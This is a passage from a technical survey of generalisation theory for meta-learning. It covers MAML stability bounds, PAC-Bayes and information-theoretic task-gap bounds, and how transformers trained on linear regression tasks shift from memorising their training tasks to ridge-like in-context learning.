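$F$ is therefore $E_{\text{fresh}}$ for MAML. Training minimises an estimate of $F$ computed from $2m$ examples from each task, $m$ for support sets and the other $m$ for queries.

The main assumption is that the loss on every example is strongly convex in the weights, meaning that its curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction, so it has a single lowest point. The weights must stay in a region where no gradient is longer than $G$. Both the gradient and the curvature must change gradually as the weights move, with $L$ limiting how fast the gradient changes. The inner step must be small enough that the loss after adaptation is also strongly convex. No single example may have positive probability, so that sampled examples are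 all different. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so the bounds do not cover the image experiments described earlier.

A model with one weight does meet all these conditions. In this example, each task is a noise-free line $y = sx$ with its own slope $s$, and $x$ is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The model predicts $\theta x$ under squared loss. With an inner step size of 1/16 and a large support set, adaptation moves $\theta$ about 29% of the way to $s$.

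### Recurring tasks

If training runs for enough steps, the trained weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat\theta)\big] - \min_\theta F(\theta) \;\le\; C\,\frac{G^2(1+\alpha L k)}{\mu\, m n}$$

where $C$ is a fixed number. Only the product $mn$ matters, so 50 tasks with 200 examples each give the same guarantee as 200 tasks with 50 examples each. For small support sets no analysis could improve on this rate, because a known lower bound for gradient descent on strongly convex losses also shrinks as $1/(mn)$. For large support sets the factor $k$ makes the bound too loose. Fallah and colleagues give an improved version for that case, in which the part that grows with $k$ is capped at the order of $1/\sqrt{k}$, but they are unsure whether even that version is tight.

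Only the excess loss over the best possible starting weights shrinks, and even those weights may perform poorly. Suppose the training tasks are two lines with slopes 1 and −1. The best starting weight is 0, and one inner step from there leaves a loss of about 1.2 on each line, however much data is available.

The proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much replacing a little of the training data changes the trained model. It replaces $k$ support examples and one query from a training task with fresh ones from the same task. Because the old and new examples come from the same distribution, the original model's average loss on the old examples equals the average loss on the new examples of the model trained on the swapped data. The datapoint gap therefore equals the average difference between the two models' losses on the new examples. If the swap hardly changes the model, the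 gap is small.

To see how much the swap changes the model, run MAML twice, once on each version of the data, with the same random choices of tasks and examples. Most steps use identical data in both runs, and because the losses are strongly convex, such a step brings the two sets of weights closer together. The weights move apart only when a step happens to pick a swapped example, and then only by a limited amount, since the gradients are bounded. If $d_t$ is the expected distance between the two runs after $t$ steps, $\beta_t$ the outer step size and $\lambda$ a rate of roughly $\mu/8$, then

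$$d_{t+1} \;\le\; (1-\beta_t\lambda)\,d_t + \beta_t\,\frac{8G(1+\alpha L k)}{mn}$$

The distance is at most $8G(1+\alpha Lk)/(\lambda mn)$, the level at which the pull and the push balance. Multiplying this bound by the rate at which the loss changes with the weights gives a bound on the datapoint gap.

Without convexity, nothing guarantees that the two runs move closer together. Fallah and colleagues explain that a stability argument then needs the outer steps to shrink so quickly that training may take impractically long to reach even a stationary point of the loss.

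### Unseen tasks and total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Assume as well that the loss never exceeds $M$. Then for an unseen task $T$ and any weights $\theta$,

$$\big|F_T(\theta) - F(\theta)\big| \;\le\; \frac{4\alpha G^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|D_T - D_i\big\|_{TV} + (M + 2\alpha G^2)\,\Big\|D_T - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\Big\|_{TV}$$

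The left-hand side is the size of the task gap when $T$ is the only novel task. On the right, the sum reflects the change in the support set, and the other term reflects the change in the queries.

The number of examples $m$ does not appear in this bound. Adding training tasks lowers the bound only if they bring the training data closer to the new task. If we know roughly what the new task will look like, we can also lower the bound by giving similar tasks more weight in training. The excess loss on the new task is at most the excess loss on recurring tasks plus twice the right-hand side above.

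The proof uses a coupling, which is a way of drawing random examples from two distributions in pairs. For a single training task, one can draw each pair so that one example follows the training task's distribution, the other follows the new task's, and the two differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the distributions.

The inner step averages the gradients of the $k$ support examples, so if $t$ of the $k$ support pairs differ, the adapted weights differ in proportion to $t/k$. The average of $t/k$ is the total variation distance between the two tasks, whatever the value of $k$, and this gives the support term. A cruder argument based on the probability that all $k$ pairs match would give a bound that gets worse with larger support sets, because that probability falls as $k$ grows. The query loss after adaptation lies between 0 and $M + 2\alpha G^2$, so its average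 can differ between the two tasks by at most $M + 2\alpha G^2$ times their total variation distance.

### Two lines at maximal distance

The bound can be uninformative even when the new task is very easy. Suppose MAML trains on the line $y = x$ and is then tested on a line with slope 1.01. Every example of the training task satisfies $y = x$ and no example of the new task does, so the total variation distance between the tasks is 1, the largest possible value. The bound is then $M + 6\alpha G^2$, which is more than any loss that can occur after adaptation.

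MAML starts from $\theta = 1$ and does very well on the new line, with a loss of about 0.0001 after one inner step. If the new slope is −1 instead, the loss is about 4.7. The distance is 1 in both cases, and the bound is the same.

A large upper bound on the task gap allows a large gap but does not show that one exists, so this theorem is not evidence that meta-learners fail on distant tasks. Such evidence has to come from a measured failure, like that of the pose predictors, or from a lower bound. Transformers trained on many linear tasks can solve new ones even though any two noise-free linear tasks with different weights are at distance 1 when the inputs vary continuously.

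Most tasks in the earlier sections have the same problem, because the distances are all close to 1. A picture of a new sofa almost never coincides with a picture of a training object, and a drawing of a Greek letter is not a drawing of a Tibetan one.

Adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the labels of both lines makes their examples overlap, and the total variation distance drops from 1 to about 0.06. The tasks are closer by this measure, even though their labels are harder to predict. Total variation measures how easily one can tell which task an example came from, which may have little to do with how well a learner transfers from one task to the other.

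The bound is more useful when tasks contain the same kinds of data in different proportions. For example, if the training digits are half sevens and half ones, and a new user writes 70% sevens and 30% ones in the same range of handwriting, the distance is 0.2. This fits the federated experiments of Yuan and colleagues, in which there was a clear gap between writers but almost none between mixes of digits.

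### Novel tasks from the same source

Fallah and colleagues allow the unseen task to be any task. If novel tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, one can instead bound the average error over that distribution. This bound needs no measure of distance between tasks, but it depends on how well the training tasks represent the distribution.

Yin and colleagues derived a bound of this kind for MAML with random weights. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which compares the distribution $Q$ of the trained weights with a prior $P$ that one must choose before seeing the data. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $m$ queries per task, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

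$$E_{\text{novel}} \;\le\; E_{\text{train}} + \left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{2(m-1)}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{n(m+1)}{\delta}}$$

The proof applies a standard PAC-Bayes theorem at two levels. Within each task, the theorem relates the loss on the $m$ queries to the expected loss on all possible queries. Across tasks, it relates the average over the $n$ training tasks to the average over the source. A union bound then combines these $n + 1$ statements by dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them.

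The pose experiment had 50 training objects and drew 15 queries per object in each round. At 95% confidence, and with no divergence at all between the trained weights and the prior, the penalty added to the training error is

$$(0.189 + 0.101)\times\sqrt{\ln 16{,}000} \;\approx\; 0.90$$

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is almost vacuous even in this best case. This case is also unrealistic, because zero divergence means the weights are still random draws from the prior. Giving a single weight a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 3.3 bits of divergence from a standard normal prior, which is enough to raise the penalty just above 1.

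The formula does show how tasks and examples play different parts. The table gives the penalty at zero divergence and 95% confidence.

| Training tasks | 15 queries per task | 1,500 queries per task |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

With 50 tasks, a hundred times as many queries halve the penalty, but adding more after that helps little. The penalty falls no lower than about 0.43, because more queries don't shrink the task term, and then rises slowly because the logarithm grows with $m$. This rise comes from how the proof divides $\delta$. Giving half of $\delta$ to the statement about the source and half to the 50 tasks would lower the limit to about 0.28, but getting below that would still require more tasks.

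Yin and colleagues used the bound mainly to justify meta-regularisation. Replacing the square root in the bound with a linear function gives the method's penalty term. For the numbers above, the penalty's strength $\beta$ would be about 0.05, but in their experiments they tuned it on validation data.

### When the per-task term disappears

With only 15 queries per task, the penalty stays high however many tasks there are. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Training Strategy for Modern Meta-Learning* (2020), derived a bound that has no per-task term at all. Let $\kappa$ be the most by which leaving out one training task can change the loss on any task's queries. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

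$$E_{\text{novel}} \;\le\; E_{\text{train}} + 2\kappa + (4n\kappa + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

They show that $\kappa$ is at most proportional to $1/n$ when training goes through the tasks one at a time and the loss is smooth enough. The whole penalty then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, even with one example per class.

This does not contradict the PAC-Bayes bound, because both are upper bounds and they are derived differently. The argument of Yin and colleagues uses the true error of every training task as an intermediate step, so all 50 estimates of those errors must be accurate at once, which takes many queries per task. Predicting the error on novel tasks only requires the average of the estimates to be accurate. The inner learner has not seen the queries, so a task's query loss is an unbiased estimate of its error, and the chance errors of different tasks tend to cancel. For example,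 one query from each of 1,000 alphabets would give a good estimate of the average error across alphabets, but a very poor estimate of the error on Greek.

Outer training fits the shared weights to those same queries. The bound accounts for this through $\kappa$, by treating each task, with all its data, as a single datapoint.

The same shortcut works for PAC-Bayes. One can apply the standard theorem once, treating each task's support and query sets together as one datapoint. At zero divergence the penalty is then $\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)/(2(n-1))}$. For 50 tasks this is 0.27, compared with 0.90 before, so most of the earlier penalty came from the method of proof.

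The shortcut depends on separate support and query sets. Older theory measured the training loss on the same examples that the inner learner had just fitted. That loss is too low by an amount that depends on the number of examples, so the bound needs a per-task term to correct it. Chen, Wu and colleagues also analysed leave-one-out training, which holds out each support example in turn and predicts it from the others. With this training, the penalty for nearest-centroid classifiers shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/m$.

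They acknowledge that a bound without $m$ does not prove that the gap is independent of $m$, so they measured the gap. After training on 1,000 sine-wave tasks, the gap under leave-one-out training fell quickly as the support sets grew towards ten examples. Under support/query training, the gap was much smaller to begin with and did not fall in the same way. In another regression test, the support/query gap stayed roughly flat as the support sets grew from 2 examples to 20,000. A larger support set can still lower the error on both training and novel tasks, even when the gap between them stays flat.

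They ran the classification tests on miniImageNet. The theorem assumes that training and test tasks come from one distribution, which Setlur and colleagues dispute for this benchmark. If they are right, the theorem covers new groups of the training classes but not the novel classes, however many groups the researchers draw. It is therefore compatible with the task gaps of 13 to 28 points that Meta-Baseline showed on miniImageNet.

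Chen, Wu and colleagues present their result as applicable to neural networks, since it does not require convexity. But Fallah and colleagues' warning about shrinking step sizes for non-convex losses seems to apply here too.

### Baxter's environment of tasks

The distinction between the roles of tasks and examples goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000). In this model, a learner samples tasks from an environment and uses them to choose a hypothesis space, the set of predictors it will consider for later tasks. A good space is small but contains an accurate predictor for most tasks in the environment, so the learner needs only a few examples of a later task to find one.

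Baxter proved one theorem for novel tasks and another for a fixed set of training tasks. The theorem for novel tasks requires enough tasks for the learner to be confident about the environment, and enough examples of each to be confident about the individual tasks. The theorem for fixed tasks requires only enough examples, so a learner with plenty of data on three tasks can have a guarantee for those three but not for a fourth.

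The clearest case is a neural network in which all tasks share $b$ feature weights and each task adds $a$ output weights of its own. At a fixed accuracy, the number of examples needed per task is at most of the order of

$$a + \frac{b}{n}$$

With 10 output weights and 10,000 feature weights, and ignoring the constant factor, a single task needs 10,010 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 110, and with 10,000 tasks, each needs 11. The examples needed to learn the features are divided among the tasks, but each task still needs 10 examples to learn its own output weights. For the features to work on novel tasks, the number of training tasks must be of the order of $b$, which is 10,000 here.

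Some tasks can have a high error even when the average error over the environment is low. If the average is 5%, Markov's inequality implies that at most a tenth of tasks have an error of 50% or more, but a user's own task could be among them.

Baxter's earlier paper, *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, had already warned that without a lower bound of the same form, the formula does not show that learning tasks together takes fewer examples than learning them separately. The upper bound for separate learning might be too high. In the 2000 paper, Baxter supplied a matching lower bound for networks whose features are either on or off.

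The earlier paper avoided the problem in another way, by measuring information instead of counting examples. For nearly all environments, the information needed per task approaches $a' + b'\,(\ln n)/n$ as the number of tasks $n$ grows, where $a'$ is what a learner would need if it already knew the environment and $b'$ reflects how many kinds of environment are possible. This is an asymptotic equality, so learning more tasks does reduce the information needed for each. There is no saving if the learner knows the environment from the start, because one task then provides no information about another.

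### Information-theoretic bounds under task shift

When novel tasks come from a different source, the bound again includes a term for the distance between the two sources. Jose and colleagues measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sources' data distributions or, in other versions of the bound, by the ratio of the probabilities that the two sources give to the training tasks. They also allowed some training tasks to come from the new source. Minimising their PAC-Bayes bound instead of the plain training loss could lower the error on the new source when tasks and examples were few. With more data, the two methods became the same.

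Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a policy chooses actions and collects rewards. A task $\mathcal{M}_i$ specifies where an episode starts, how the situation changes after each action, and what reward follows. Let $J$ be the expected total reward, with rewards between 0 and 1 and each step counting for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. Let $\phi_i$ be the weights of the policy after adaptation to task $i$. Then

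$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{novel}}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{train}}\|P_{\text{novel}})} + \sqrt{\frac{I(\theta;\mathcal{M}_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i I(\phi_i;\mathcal{M}_i\mid\theta)}{n}}\right)$$

The mutual information terms measure how closely the shared weights and the adapted policies have fitted the training tasks. The term for the shared weights shrinks as $n$ grows if their information about the tasks grows more slowly than the number of tasks, but the divergence between the sources does not shrink.

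Liu splits that divergence into parts for the starting situation, the effects of actions and the rewards, which at least shows where a mismatch arises. Differences in the effects of actions and the rewards can add up over an episode. The total reward cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence passes 0.5 nats, or about 0.7 bits. Over 100 steps, a difference of 0.005 nats per step brings Liu's estimate of the divergence to 0.5 nats.

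Unlike total variation distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence can also be infinite. It is infinite for the lines with slopes 1 and 1.01, and for two tasks with fixed rewards whose goals differ slightly.

It is also infinite when the novel tasks are a subset of the training tasks, because the training source then produces tasks that the new source never does. This is awkward because training broadly and then specialising is common practice. Liu therefore derived a separate bound for supervised meta-learning that compares performance on paired datasets from the tasks of interest, and extended it to reinforcement learning. This bound sums contributions from all $n$ training tasks but divides only by the number of training tasks of the relevant kind. Adding unrelated tasks can therefore worsen the guarantee, though experiments are needed to show whether it also worsens the learner's performance.

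## Linear regression from a limited number of training tasks

An error bound gives only an upper limit on error. In linear regression, researchers can also calculate the lowest error that any learner could reach. The ideal predictor for a set of training tasks differs from the ideal predictor for new tasks, so they can check which of the two a trained network resembles. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) compared transformers that learn in context with both predictors. They found that which one a transformer resembles depends on the number of training tasks.

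Each task is a vector $w$ of $D$ numbers, usually eight. An input $x$ is a list of $D$ random numbers, and its label is

$$y = w \cdot x + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The transformer reads 16 input–label pairs from one task and predicts each label from the pairs before it, so one sequence tests it with support sets of every size from 0 to 15. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. Every training sequence used one of these vectors, with new inputs and new noise.

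They then measured error on new sequences from the $M$ training tasks ($E_{\text{fresh}}$) and on sequences from newly drawn vectors ($E_{\text{novel}}$). Because no sequence recurs in training, the loss on each new batch estimates $E_{\text{fresh}}$, and there is practically no datapoint gap. The new vectors come from the same source as the training vectors, so any task gap can only come from the limited number of training tasks.

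### Two ideal estimators

Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the possible answers, weighted by how probable each is given the support examples. Those probabilities depend on which tasks were possible in the first place.

If the only possible tasks are the $M$ training vectors $w_1, \dots, w_M$, the best estimate of the task is a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w_{\text{known}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i\cdot x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_l\cdot x_j)^2\big)}$$

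A training task gets a large weight $p_i$ if it fits the support examples well. Raventós and colleagues call the estimator that uses these weights the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator. We call it the known-tasks estimator for short.

If the task can be any vector from the standard normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

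Here $X$ has one support input per row, $y$ lists the labels and $I$ is the identity matrix. Without the term $\sigma^2 I$ this would be ordinary least squares. The extra term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when the labels are noisier.

A case with one dimension shows how far the two can differ. Suppose the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and −1. A new task has slope 2, and its support examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The line with slope 1 misses these labels by 1 and 2, so its squared errors add up to 5. The line with slope −1 misses them by 3 and 6, for a total of 45. The weights are therefore in the ratio $e^{-10}$ to $e^{-90}$. Neither line fits, but slope 1 fits so much less badly that it gets practically all the weight, and the known-tasks estimator answers about 1. Ridge regression answers

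$$\frac{1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 4}{1^2 + 2^2 + 0.25} = \frac{10}{5.25} \approx 1.90$$

For the old task of slope 1, with support examples (1, 1) and (2, 2), the known-tasks estimator gives a slope of almost exactly 1. Ridge gives $5/5.25$, or about 0.95, because it pulls the estimate towards zero. The known-tasks estimator is therefore more accurate than ridge on old tasks but less accurate on new ones.

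When the true slope is 2, more support examples do not correct the known-tasks estimator. Its slope estimates always lie between −1 and 1, so further examples only increase the probability it assigns to slope 1. The ridge estimate, however, approaches 2 as the number of examples grows.

The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated slope when the labels are noisy. The support inputs are still 1 and 2, and the new slopes come from a standard normal distribution.

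| Estimator | Old slopes, 1 and −1 | New slopes | Task gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-tasks | almost 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Ridge | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |

Ridge regression has no task gap here because it does not use the training slopes, and because those slopes are on average as large as the new ones.

### Behaviour below and above the threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for each value of $M$. The total amount of data was always the same, at 500,000 steps of 256 sequences.

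With up to about $2^6$ (64) training tasks, the network's errors closely matched those of the known-tasks estimator. The network did as well as possible on the training tasks and much worse than ridge on new ones. With more tasks, its errors moved towards those of ridge on both. The known-tasks estimator also approaches ridge as $M$ grows, since the known tasks gradually fill the space, but the network did so with far fewer tasks. It therefore outperformed the known-tasks estimator on new tasks but did slightly worse on the training tasks.

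The researchers then varied the amount of data per task by raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and 1,024 while keeping the tasks the same. With up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, the extra data made the network specialise in those tasks, as one would expect. Its predictions moved away from ridge and towards the known-tasks estimator, which made them worse on new tasks. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks or more, the extra data instead made the network more like ridge, on both old and new tasks.

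The effect of more data changes sign at the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ training tasks. Performance on new tasks had already been improving gradually from $2^6$ tasks on. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold. When the researchers changed both and kept the total number of sequences constant, the network's behaviour did not change.

Raventós and colleagues extrapolate from finite runs that, with unlimited data per task, the gradual change from one estimator to the other would become a sudden jump. Results from a smaller network give this some support, since its threshold stayed between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks when the data increased eightfold.

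They also tested tasks on the path between two training vectors, rescaled to a typical length. Halfway along, where the task is least like either vector, the network trained on $2^5$ tasks did as badly as the known-tasks estimator. The network trained on $2^{10}$ tasks did better than that estimator but worse than ridge, and the one trained on $2^{15}$ matched ridge.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later reported the same shift for linear regression and for a problem about drawing balls from urns, and described the effect as very robust.

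### Dimension, weight decay and model size

The threshold depends on the network and on the dimension of the tasks:

| Layers | Width of embeddings | Dimension $D$ | Threshold (training tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 8 | $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ |
| 8 | 128 | 8 | $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 8 | about $2^{14}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 16 | about $2^{15}$ |
| 12 | 256 | 32 | about $2^{16}$ |

The threshold roughly doubled with each doubling of the dimension. This is much slower than the growth in the number of training tasks the known-tasks estimator needs to do well, which is exponential in the dimension because some training task has to lie near every new one. With $2^{20}$ training tasks, the network stayed close to ridge in every dimension tested, while the known-tasks estimator moved further from ridge as the dimension rose.

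Larger networks can need more training tasks. Adding layers or widening the embeddings raised the threshold of the four-layer network. This fits the account of memorisation as storage, since the eight-layer network has about eight times as many weights in its layers as the four-layer one and a threshold about eight times as high. But widening the eight-layer network further did not change its threshold, so capacity cannot be the only factor.

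The small network switched to the general rule at a lower threshold but applied it less accurately, and its predictions stayed further from those of ridge regression even above that threshold. The image experiments of Kirsch and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because only a sufficiently large network learned to learn in general. The two results are compatible if the general rule itself requires some capacity and networks can use any remaining capacity to store tasks.

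Weight decay had a similar mixed effect. Raising it over three orders of magnitude consistently lowered the threshold, but networks above it then matched ridge regression less closely.

### Blurred memories of the training tasks

A network with thousands of tasks to store might keep only an imprecise record of each. Its predictions on new tasks would then improve by accident, because a blurred task covers some of the space around it. Raventós and colleagues tested this explanation with a smoothed version of the known-tasks estimator, which replaces each known vector $w_i$ with a normal distribution of variance $\epsilon^2$ around it. For each known task it forms the estimate

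$$\hat w_i = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X + \tfrac{1}{\epsilon^2} I\Big)^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y + \tfrac{1}{\epsilon^2} w_i\Big)$$

and then averages these estimates, with more weight on the tasks that explain the support examples better. Each $\hat w_i$ is a ridge regression that pulls towards a known task instead of towards zero. In the one-dimensional example with $\epsilon^2 = 0.25$, the smoothed estimator answers 1.83 on the new task of slope 2 and still almost exactly 1 on the old one.

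The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the lowest error on new tasks, which favours this explanation as much as possible. The transformer still did better with $2^{13}$ or more training tasks, so a uniform blur around every training task can't be the whole explanation, though a network's memory could be imperfect in other ways.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied tasks that are Markov chains, in which each symbol in a sequence is drawn with fixed probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. With about $2^8$ or more training chains, the network memorised only some of them. Linear extrapolation suggests that it would memorise none beyond roughly 5,000 chains.

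### Why the training loss stayed above its minimum

The known-tasks estimator has the lowest possible expected loss on the training tasks. For any other predictor $f$, the loss exceeds this minimum by the mean squared difference between the two sets of predictions:

$$L_{\text{old}}(f) = L_{\text{old}}(\hat y_{\text{known}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(f - \hat y_{\text{known}})^2\big]$$

This holds because $\hat y_{\text{known}}$ is the average label given the examples, so the difference between the label and $\hat y_{\text{known}}$ is uncorrelated with anything computed from those examples. The same equation holds for new tasks with ridge in place of $\hat y_{\text{known}}$.

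A network that reached the minimum loss on the training tasks would therefore be the known-tasks estimator and would predict poorly on new tasks. A network that matched ridge would have a higher training loss. In the one-dimensional example, ridge has a squared slope error of 0.048 on the training tasks, while the known-tasks estimator's error is close to zero.

The sacrifice gets smaller as training tasks are added, because the two estimators become more alike. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) points out that the sacrifice never disappears while the number of training tasks is finite. A network can always lower its training loss a little by specialising, but it then does worse on other tasks.

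The equation rules out only an exact match with both best estimators, so the sacrifice can be small. For example, an estimator that gives half its prior probability to the two known slopes and half to the normal distribution produces estimates of about 0.99 on the old task and 1.90 on the new one, close to the best estimate for each. But training does not reward the part of this estimator that covers new slopes. The transformers with many training tasks did not match it closely, since their error on old tasks remained visibly above the minimum.

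Something other than the training loss must therefore favour the general rule. Too little training could be the reason, but the small network's threshold did not move when Raventós and colleagues trained it for four times as many steps. (Below the threshold, the network's resemblance to ridge also changes over training, which matters for when to stop.) They suggest that training has an implicit bias towards simpler solutions. Consistent with this, weight decay, which explicitly favours small weights, lowered the threshold.

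They also compared networks trained on $M$ tasks with networks that received a new task in every sequence. They averaged the weights of one network of each kind and measured the averaged network's loss on the $M$ tasks. If this loss is much higher than that of the two original networks, a barrier of high loss separates them. The barrier was large when $M$ was below about $2^{13}$ and small when it was above. Networks trained on many tasks therefore end up in the same region of weights as networks that receive a new task in every sequence, although this does not explain why.

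The researchers also tested whether transformers default to ridge whatever the task distribution. They drew the task vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, so ridge is no longer optimal. The threshold again fell between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks. Above it, the network's error on new tasks approached that of a network trained on unlimited Laplace tasks, so it had evidently learned about the task distribution from a finite sample.

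### An exact theory for linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated both errors for a much simpler network. It has a single attention layer, without the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Apart from one extra term, its prediction for a query $x$ after $K$ support examples is

$$\hat y = x^\top\, \Gamma \left(\frac{D}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} y_j x_j\right)$$

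In the theory, each of an input's $D$ coordinates has variance $1/D$, so the expression in brackets is a noisy estimate of the task vector $w$. Meta-training learns the matrix $\Gamma$ that corrects this estimate. Because the prediction is linear in $\Gamma$, meta-training amounts to a single linear regression with about $D^2$ unknowns, and random matrix theory gives the errors of its solution. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree closely with the results.

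Three ratios determine the errors when everything is large. They are the number of tasks per dimension, $\kappa = M/D$, the number of support examples per dimension, $\alpha = K/D$, and the number of training sequences per unknown, $\tau = N/D^2$, where $N$ is the number of sequences. The full formulas are long, but they become short when the support sets are very large and both $\kappa$ and $\tau$ exceed 1:

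$$E_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\tau}{\tau - 1}, \qquad E_{\text{novel}} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2\,\kappa}{(\kappa-1)(\tau-1)}$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the task gap:

$$E_{\text{novel}} - E_{\text{fresh}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{(\kappa-1)(\tau-1)}$$

With a noise variance of 0.25, twice as many tasks as dimensions and three times as many sequences as unknowns, the error is 0.375 on fresh data from old tasks and 0.5 on new tasks. The training error, from ordinary regression theory, is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/\tau)$, or about 0.17. The datapoint gap is therefore about 0.21 and the task gap is 0.125. With eleven tasks per dimension instead of two, the task gap falls to 0.0125 and the datapoint gap stays the same.

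More sequences from the same tasks also shrink this task gap, as they did for the transformers above their threshold. The distance term in the MAML bound of Fallah and colleagues does not suggest this effect.

With fewer tasks than dimensions, more data cannot close the gap. If the labels have no noise and both the support sets and the number of training sequences are very large, the task gap is

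$$1 - \kappa \quad \text{for } \kappa < 1, \qquad 0 \quad \text{for } \kappa > 1$$

This is because 50 task vectors span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, so training doesn't teach $\Gamma$ to pass on anything about the other 50. On average, half the squared length of a new task vector lies in those other dimensions, and the network loses that half.

Lu and colleagues also calculated the task gap of the two ideal estimators. Ridge has a gap of zero, as in the one-dimensional example. The known-tasks estimator's gap falls very slowly, because the number of tasks it needs is exponential in the dimension, whereas the gap for linear attention shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$. Linear attention needs only enough training tasks to show which directions task vectors can take, rather than a training task near each new one.

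The threshold in this theory is one task per dimension, or eight tasks for $D = 8$, whereas the transformers trained by Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000 tasks. Linear attention is less able to specialise to its training tasks because it has only 72 parameters in eight dimensions and cannot store thousands of task vectors. The theory explains how a limited number of tasks can be enough, but it does not predict the threshold for a large transformer.

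Lu and colleagues also ran nonlinear transformers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions, and the task gap approached zero at slightly less than one task per dimension. They suggest that the stronger network may make better use of its tasks. The amount of data probably matters too, because fewer sequences give a network less opportunity to memorise each task. Lu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of $10D^2$ sequences, which is 400 per task for 40 tasks in 40 dimensions, while Raventós and colleagues gave each of 64 tasks two million.

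A network that predicted zero for every input would have no task gap, so a small gap does not show that a network predicts well. Raventós and colleagues set a stricter test by comparing the network's predictions with those of ridge regression.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

The original theory draws training and test tasks from the same distribution. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, let the two distributions differ and allow task vectors to vary much more in some directions than in others. The error on new tasks then has an extra term, which is large when the new tasks lie mostly in directions where the training tasks varied little.

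For such badly matched tasks, adding training tasks can increase the error, probably because the network learns more clearly from a larger sample which directions are weak and learns to discount them. When training tasks were few, concentrating them in the leading directions gave a lower error than drawing them from the test distribution. Across test distributions, the mismatch term had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the error of a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, compared with 0.39 for a standard measure of similarity. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied how much of the task space the training tasks cover and found a transition there as well.

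Real tasks are rarely linear. In *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the label is a nonlinear function $f$ of $w \cdot x$ plus noise. Linear attention learns only the linear part of $f$, and the rest acts like additional label noise. For $f = \tanh$, this adds about 0.027 to the noise variance, and the error on new tasks levels off at this higher value however many tasks the network trains on. If $f$ has no linear part, as with a symmetrical curve like a parabola, the network learns nothing useful from the support set, regardless of the number of training tasks.

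Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, added a nonlinear step to the network and compared two places to put it. The kernel learner passes each input through a fixed nonlinear map and then applies linear attention. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function to the result. The paper's "memorization error" and "generalization error" correspond to $E_{\text{fresh}}$ and $E_{\text{novel}}$.

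The feature learner usually reached a low error with fewer training sequences. The kernel learner could do better on the training tasks when there were few of them and plenty of training data, conditions that favour memorisation. The kernel learner also has many more trainable parameters, because its attention matrix acts on the expanded inputs. To use the part of $f$ that corresponds to a polynomial of degree $r$, it needs on the order of $D^r$ support examples, whereas the feature learner can use all the parts at once with a number of examples proportional to $D$.

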